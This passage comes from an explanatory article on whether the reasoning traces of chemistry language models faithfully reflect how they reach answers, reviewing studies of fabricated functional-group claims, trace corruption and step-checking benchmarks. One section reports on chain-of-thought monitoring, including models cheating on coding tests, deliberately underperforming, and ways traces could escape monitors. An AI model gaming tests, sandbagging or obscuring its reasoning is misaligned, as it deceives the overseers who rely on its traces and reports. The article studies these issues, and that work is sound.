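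The result doesn't refute Emmons and colleagues' experiments, which probably reached level 3, where Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become readable if the run of passes is long enough. This suggests that a chemist can trust a long trace more for its main argument than for subtle influences on the answer. A model may have to write down how it joins the fragments of a molecule, but it could also favour a familiar drug because of a word in the question and never mention that influence.

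### Traces from the wrong maze

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, from the English text that a reader sees in them. A model may need the tokens without using them in the sense in which people read them, so the argument from necessity does not by itself show that a trace means what it appears to mean.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Semantics* that this step can fail. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, the models wrote a search record in the style of A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Every line of the record has an exact meaning, so a program could check whether the search was valid.

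The researchers trained some models on correct records and others on records from different mazes. They trained both types on mazes from one generator, then tested them on new mazes from that generator and on cave-like mazes from another. The table shows how often each type found a valid path.

| Text before the path in training | Mazes of the familiar type | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
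| The correct search | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| A search of a different maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The models trained on mismatched records never wrote a valid search, yet they did slightly better than the models trained on correct records. Reinforcement learning raised their score on familiar mazes further, to 99.5%. In models trained on another type of maze, it raised accuracy from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of correct answers that came with a valid search fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

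A large gain from writing a trace doesn't show that the trace describes how the model found the answer. Gemini's scores on ChemIQ rose steeply with its token budget, for example, but that doesn't show that its traces are faithful. This also fits what Li and colleagues proved about rewards that depend only on the answer.

The experiment doesn't show that the traces of commercial models are meaningless. The researchers taught the maze models to write irrelevant records, and nobody knows how those models found their paths. The extra passes through the model may have helped, or the additional text may have made training more effective. When models learned from correct records instead, 97.7% of their correct answers on familiar mazes came with a valid search. The result is also consistent with Lanham and colleagues' finding that rows of dots didn't help a model that had never learned to use them.

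*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) takes a position between these extremes. When its researchers removed everything from a trace except numbers and symbols, performance hardly changed, so it seemed to depend mostly on the intermediate results and little on the sentences around them. The numbers didn't have to be readable either. A model multiplying five-digit numbers did slightly better when a single special token stood for each intermediate result, although this format did worse on another type of problem with larger numbers.

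In a chemistry trace, the corresponding intermediate results are atom counts, partial structures and SMILES strings. If the same pattern holds, the answer is likely to depend more on these than on the fluent explanation that connects them.

### What developers can read, and what outsiders can test

Developers of the most capable models use readable traces to look for misbehaviour. For this they need monitorability, which Bürger and colleagues, following earlier work, define as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's actions. A trace can be monitorable without being complete. For example, if a model writes that it will make a coding test pass without solving the problem, a monitor can catch this even if the trace omits much of the rest of the computation.

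Bürger and colleagues cite work in which monitors reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks, and other work in which they were less successful at detecting models that deliberately underperformed. They add that even a necessary trace might stop being useful for monitoring if a developer trains directly against its contents, if the model gains strong control over what it writes there, or if its reasoning becomes illegible.

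*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against reading these tokens as thoughts at all. It notes with some irony that other researchers have publicly asked developers to keep traces interpretable enough to monitor. That request makes sense only if training can preserve or destroy readability, and the experiments with mazes suggest that it can.

Outsiders can run few of these tests on the leading closed models because they can't cut, corrupt or resample a raw trace that the company withholds. They can still plant a hint or reverse a question, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model or the summariser may have left it out, as with the six rings. Researchers who want to know whether an answer depends on a particular chemical statement therefore mostly have to work with open models.

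## Tests of faithfulness in chemistry models

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind in chemistry and released it as a preprint in July 2026. They used open models so they could check the statements about a molecule in a trace and rewrite the trace to see whether the answer changed. They tested three chemistry models, Chem-R (8 billion parameters), ether0 (24 billion) and ChemDFM-R (14 billion), and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs (8 billion).

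Each model answered 16,107 questions in twelve task variants. In one variant, caption-to-molecule, the model turned a written description into a SMILES string. The others were describing a molecule in words, retrosynthesis, and nine tasks in which the model designed, edited or optimised a molecule.

### Counting fabricated claims

Li and colleagues' software searches each trace for names from a fixed list of functional groups and ring systems. RDKit then looks for each named group in the relevant structures. In caption-to-molecule, a claim counts as grounded if the group appears in the description, the model's answer or the reference answer. Otherwise, it counts as fabricated.

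A trace's fabrication score depends on the share of its claims that have no support:

$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{grounded claims}}{\text{all claims}}, \qquad \text{score} = \min(100,\ \kappa u)$$

The constant $\kappa$ is 75 for caption-to-molecule and 60 for the other tasks. Suppose a model correctly answers `CC(=O)NCCCCN`, the N-acetyl-1,4-diaminobutane from the NMR problem, and its trace lists an amide, a primary amine and a carboxylic acid. Only the carboxylic acid is fabricated, so $u$ is 1/3 and the score is 25. In a real example, Chem-R described nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none, then gave exactly the right structure.

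All four models fabricated claims. The best model fabricated about one in seven of its claims, and Chem-R fabricated 22.6%. The Llama model from which Wang and colleagues built Chem-R fabricated 34.7%, so chemistry training reduced the rate.

The rate of fabricated claims also depends on the task. Chem-R's average score was 6.7 on caption-to-molecule and 15.1 on retrosynthesis. Dividing each score by its $\kappa$ gives rates of roughly 9% and 25%. In caption-to-molecule, the description often names the groups that the molecule should have, which probably makes it easier to write true statements about them.

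### Right answers beside fabricated claims

On caption-to-molecule, 35% of Chem-R's traces contained at least one fabricated claim. Li and colleagues also report how many of these came with exactly correct answers, and the figures for wrong answers follow by subtraction:

| | No fabricated claim | At least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Wrong answer | 37% | 22% | 59% |
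| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

About 31% of the exactly correct answers came with a fabricated claim. The correlation between the fabrication score and correctness was below 0.02 in absolute value. For a chemist who runs every trace through RDKit, a trace without fabricated claims has a 43% chance of leading to the right molecule (28/65), and a trace with one has a 37% chance (13/35). That difference is too small to help much in deciding which answers to trust.

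But part of this near-independence follows from the definition of a fabricated claim. Suppose Chem-R's trace wrongly states that a molecule has a carboxylic acid group, and its answer includes one. The answer is wrong, but the claim matches it, so the claim doesn't count as fabricated. (Li and colleagues score the wrong structure separately, as an error in the output.) The measure therefore excludes false claims that the model uses in its answer. The false claims it does count are mostly ones the model didn't use, so we should expect them to have little to do with whether the answer is right.

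The low correlation therefore can't show that false statements in traces are harmless. Li and colleagues had to change the statements to find out whether they influence the answer.

### Changing the trace and the question

They took traces that contained no fabricated claims and replaced one true functional group in each with a random wrong one. They then measured the probability that the model assigned to its original, correct answer. For Chem-R, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.0007 after this change, and by 0.20 after the same replacement in the description. At these averages, the probability of a 30-token answer would fall by about 2% after the change to the trace ($e^{-0.0007 \times 30} \approx 0.98$) and by more than 99% after the change to the description.

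They also had the model write its answer again after each change, this time with every group name in the trace replaced, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The table shows the results for Chem-R. The three sets of answers differ, so the percentages can be compared only within a set.

| Correct answers tested | What the researchers changed | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,950, from three tasks | Group names in the trace, to synonyms | 2.3% |
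| | Group names in the trace, to wrong groups | 7% |
| | The whole trace, to one about another molecule | About 30% |
| 669, tested both ways | Group names in the trace, to wrong groups | 5.1% |
| | A group in the question, to a wrong one | 41.3% |
| Those with a structural draft in the trace | Group names in the trace, to wrong groups | 5.7% |
| | The draft, to a valid but wrong structure | 11.4% |

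Wrong group names had a small effect. Li and colleagues describe the 7% as close to the result for synonyms, but it is three times as high. With nearly 5,000 answers, the difference can't be chance, so the statements do sometimes affect the answers.

The 41.3% shows that the method can detect an influence when there is one. It doesn't show that the model behaves badly, because changing "amide" to "ester" in the description makes the old answer wrong, and a good solver should give a different one. Similarly, a model that keeps its answer despite a corrupted trace may be doing the right thing, since a sensible chemist who found a note that contradicted the question would go by the question.

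A corrupted statement might also have had little effect because it only repeated the description, which was still intact. Li and colleagues tested this by separately examining claims the model had worked out itself, and found equally small effects. But the trace may also contain a functional group such as an amide in a SMILES string, and corrupting the word "amide" doesn't change the string.

### Structural drafts

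A structural draft is a whole or partial SMILES string that a model writes in its trace before the answer. Suppose the trace for acetanilide, `CC(=O)Nc1ccccc1`, contains the fragment `Nc1ccccc1`. If someone changes the fragment to `Oc1ccccc1` and the model then answers with the ester `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1`, the model evidently built its answer from the draft.

Li and colleagues made changes of this kind without altering the prose. In Chem-R, a wrong draft spoiled twice as many answers as wrong group names did. Wrong drafts also spoiled answers when the model had not already written a finished answer that it could copy. Of the traces with drafts, 77% contained only part of the structure, and among these a wrong draft spoiled 11.5% of the answers.

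The comparison isn't quite even, because a wrong structure in the draft is a bigger change than a wrong group name in the prose. A fairer test would have compared changing one functional group in the draft with changing the same group in the prose. In another test, hiding the draft behind a placeholder spoiled fewer answers than a wrong draft did. Chem-R can therefore often answer correctly without its draft, although a wrong one may mislead it.

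Li and colleagues conclude that the trace is a "hallucination-prone molecular scratchpad", in which the model keeps pieces of molecular structure among unreliable prose. The results don't fit the idea that the traces are faithful explanations. If a faithful explanation describes a molecule by its functional groups, it should name groups that the molecule has, and changing them in the trace should usually affect the answer. But wrong drafts and traces from other molecules did change some answers, so the traces can't all be justifications written after the answer was fixed.

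I would accept this as a description of Chem-R's traces taken together, but not of each one.

About 70% of the model's correct answers stayed correct even when the researchers replaced its reasoning trace with one about a different molecule. The original trace may well have contributed nothing to those answers, though it was essential for others. A reader can't tell from a single trace whether the answer depended on it.

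### ChemDFM-R and ether0

Only 8% of the traces behind ChemDFM-R's correct answers contain a draft structure, and Li and colleagues use the model as a negative control. But when it does write a draft, a wrong one makes 7.3% of the answers wrong, not far from Chem-R's 11.4%. The two models may differ more in how often they write structures down than in how they use them.

To find out what else ChemDFM-R might rely on, the researchers measured saliency, which estimates how strongly small changes in each token of the trace affect the probability of the answer. In Chem-R, SMILES fragments were 2.5 times as salient as the average token, and functional-group words were less salient than average. In ChemDFM-R, SMILES fragments were only 1.2 times as salient as average. ChemDFM-R's answers seemed to respond more to numbered positions, parts of names and descriptions of the scaffold (a molecule's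 rings and the links between them).

That would make ChemDFM-R's traces working notes too, but written in words. The evidence is much weaker than for Chem-R, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because their categories don't separate these words cleanly and they didn't test the effect of changing the words.

In ether0, SMILES fragments were 1.6 times as salient as the average token, which suggests that the model also uses its drafts. But the researchers report no test in which they corrupted those drafts, so the causal evidence covers only Chem-R and the version of it that they trained.

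### Paying for true claims

Li and colleagues then trained Chem-R further with a reward that also depends on its claims, and called the result Chem-R-Faithful. The reward is

$$r = 0.1\,F + 0.4\,A \cdot [\text{no fabricated claim}] + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{H}{100}\right) + 0.2\,G$$

Here $F$ is the score for format and $A$ the score for the answer. The bracket is 1 if the trace has no fabricated claim and 0 otherwise, so a single fabrication costs the model all its credit for the answer. $H$ is an overall error score, and the fabrication score makes up a quarter of it. $G$ rewards grounded claims, so the model can't earn the maximum by making no claims at all. With $n$ grounded groups and $f$ fabricated ones, it is

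$$G = 2 \cdot \frac{\min(n, 5)}{5} \cdot \frac{n}{n + f}$$

In the example of `CC(=O)NCCCCN`, suppose that two traces both lead to the right answer in the right format and contain no other errors:

| | Mentions amide, amine and acid | Mentions amide and amine |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answer | 0 | 0.40 |
| Few errors overall | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Grounded claims | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Total reward | 0.58 | 1.06 |

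The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on the reported tasks. About 84% to 91% of the traces, depending on the task type, no longer contained any detected fabrication.

The training made the model's statements about functional groups much more accurate, but, more surprisingly, its answers depended on them even less. Among correct answers with a draft, wrong group names spoiled 5.7% in Chem-R and only 1.8% in Chem-R-Faithful, while wrong drafts spoiled 11.4% in Chem-R and 31.9% in Chem-R-Faithful. In the terms used here, the training made the traces more grounded, and the name Chem-R-Faithful is misleading.

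Chem-R-Faithful also writes its complete answer in the trace more often, in 22% of responses instead of 14%. Li and colleagues suggest this may be a shortcut, because once the model has written down a structure, it can describe the groups in that structure, and the software will find them in the answer. Such a trace contains true statements, but they describe an answer the model has already chosen.

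Another reason for caution is that the same software supplied both the training reward and the final measurement, so the model may partly have learned to avoid wordings that the software detects. The reward for grounded claims works against this, since it is given only for claims that the software can find, but a check by chemists or by independently written software would be more convincing. The researchers trained the model only once and describe it as a proof of concept.

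### Does a rejected idea count as a fabrication?

Chemists often mention a functional group in order to rule it out. A fair measure has to treat this differently from a false claim, even though both contain the same words. Here are three sentences that a trace might contain about `CC(=O)NCCCCN`:

| Sentence | Should "carboxylic acid" count as fabricated? | Rule in the published methods |
|---|---|---|
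| The molecule contains a carboxylic acid. | Yes | Counts |
| A carboxylic acid needs two oxygens, so this must be an amide. | No | None stated |
| The amide forms from a carboxylic acid and an amine. | No | Excluded, but only in caption-to-molecule |

Li and colleagues write that their software keeps claims about the relevant molecule and leaves out groups mentioned only as the source of a transformation. They give no rule for hypotheses that the model raises and then rejects. If the software counts these as claims, some of the "fabrications" are sound chemical reasoning, and the reward for Chem-R-Faithful may have trained the model to stop considering wrong candidates in its reasoning trace.

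This probably matters less for Chem-R than for models that explore more. Wang and colleagues trained Chem-R on traces that follow a fixed protocol, so its own traces are less likely to include abandoned ideas. The model with the longest traces had the highest fabrication score in the study. Its traces may have contained more fabricated claims, or more possibilities that it raised and then rejected.

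The researchers' audit is somewhat reassuring. One of them, a chemist, checked 257 extracted claims without knowing which model had written them or what the software had decided, and confirmed 249 (96.9%). But if a fifth of the audited claims were fabrications and all eight mistakes were among them, about one in six of the reported fabrications would be wrong. It also isn't clear whether the auditor would have accepted an extraction from a sentence that rejects the group. A second chemist could settle this by labelling a sample of the fabricated claims as asserted or rejected, since the researchers have published their code and the record of every claim.

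The audit did not measure recall, the share of all claims in the traces that the software finds. The software misses any wording that isn't on its list, and nobody knows whether the claims it misses are more or less accurate than those it finds. The fabrication rates therefore apply only to explicit statements about recognisable groups, not to claims about why a reaction happens or what a signal in a spectrum suggests.

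### Checking every step of a template

*From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided having to interpret free text by giving eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a template with a fixed sequence of steps for each type of task. The models must fill in each step with something software can check, such as a count, a SMILES string or a reaction type. The benchmark has 5,620 questions.

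One task is to decide whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. The model has to give the canonical string and formula for each, state whether the formulas and then the structures match, and then answer. RDKit checks the strings and formulas. The software also compares the steps with a reference solution. Other models wrote this solution after being given the correct answer, and it had to pass automatic checks.

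On average, the models answered 86.9% of these questions correctly, but only 29.9% of the completed templates matched the reference at every step. Guo and colleagues don't report how often a right answer came with a failed step, but the two totals set a minimum:

$$P(\text{right, some step fails}) \geq P(\text{right}) - P(\text{all steps match}) = 86.9\% - 29.9\% = 57.0\%$$

At least 65% of the right answers (57.0/86.9) therefore came with a step that failed. The same calculation for three models shows how much they differ:

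| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same molecule or not | 75% | 53% | 35% |
| Add a group to a molecule | 75% | 34% | 14% |
| Substitute one group for another | 45% | 18% | 9% |

*Minimum share of right answers with at least one failed step*

A model can fail a step without getting the chemistry wrong. To pass the steps on identical molecules, it has to reproduce RDKit's canonical string. A chemist would compare two drawings instead, and might well fail these steps too. In another task, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the right product of a reaction but named a different reaction type from the one in the reference, which is closer to what most people would call a right answer with a wrong reason.

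Guo and colleagues asked three chemists to judge the steps in 300 traces. The software agreed with the majority of the chemists on 87.4% of the steps, nearly as often as the chemists agreed with each other (90.1%). But a template fails if any of its steps fails, so small error rates add up. If the software wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps, about 23% of flawless five-step templates would fail, because $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$.

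Most disagreements concerned tasks with several valid approaches, such as retrosynthesis and ranking reaction conditions. In the ranking task, the low score for steps can mislead. Only 11.6% of the templates matched the reference, although 99.4% were valid in form. The models picked the best of three conditions only 33% to 38% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Because accuracy was so close to chance, the steps provide little evidence about whether sound reasoning leads to right answers.

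The templates also do not show how the models reached their answers. A reasoning model such as GPT-5.2 normally fills in a template after writing its hidden trace, so the template may be an account that the model composed after reaching its answer. The right answers therefore may not depend on the failed steps that appear with them.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of the steps. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2, run without a separate reasoning phase, the questions on identical molecules with and without the template. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 86.3% with the template, although only 23.7% of its completed templates matched the reference at every step. Writing the steps evidently helped even when some were wrong, much as Chem-R's traces can help despite their fabricated claims. When the researchers supplied correct intermediate results, accuracy rose to 100%,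 but the model may then have had to do little more than compare two strings.

### Claims by newer models

Li and colleagues' largest model has 24 billion parameters, and newer systems might make fewer false claims. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, checked models' molecular formulas against the PubChem database. Of the definite formulas the models gave, 1% were wrong for GPT-5.5, 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 20% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 46% for Qwen3-235B. Averaged over the models, the error rate was 0% for well-known compounds and 58% for the rarest and most recent ones. Formulas for new compounds therefore need checking, even when they come from a good model.

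Their study also shows that an automatic check can miss real errors and flag correct values. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave wrong formulas about half the time, and the software caught almost none of them during correction because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters. In a test on the electronic properties of materials, the software initially flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values that differed from the calculated ones in the database. Because a check can miss so many errors, it matters that Li and colleagues did not measure recall.

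Polat and colleagues then tested whether correcting false claims improves answers that depend on them, using 52 tasks such as calculating a molar mass. Accuracy did not change significantly, going from 83% to 80%. Of the 205 flagged claims they examined, 203 had no bearing on the answer. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that many statements in a trace have little influence, although Polat and colleagues' prompt had asked for some of the extra claims. Accuracy rose to 90% when the software also checked the calculated quantity.

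Newer models also have more trouble giving correct structures than naming reaction steps. In *oMeBench*, Xu and Zhang (2025) asked models for reaction mechanisms, which describe a reaction as a series of small steps with a structure after each one. In the current version of their results, GPT-5.5 scored 66.6 out of 100 for naming the type of each step, but 42.6 when the structure also had to match exactly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 47.6. A mechanism can therefore label many steps correctly and still contain the wrong molecules. The researchers had seen this problem while building the benchmark, when chemists had to correct 189 of the 196 reactions that an older Gemini model had extracted from textbooks and databases.

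None of these studies edited a frontier model's raw trace on a chemistry problem to see whether its answer would change. A project in *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a hackathon report, mapped how sentences depend on each other in traces from ether0, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that recalled facts were often central. But the project used GPT-5 to infer these dependencies from the text, so the map shows the structure of the written argument, not what produced the answer.

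No independent replication of Li and colleagues' experiments seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Other researchers could repeat them on DeepSeek R1, which is much larger than Chem-R. ChemIQ's NMR problems would be a harder test than caption-to-molecule because the model has to work out the functional groups instead of reading them in the question. If corrupting "amide" in such a trace still made little difference, the case that most of these statements have little effect on the answer would be much stronger.
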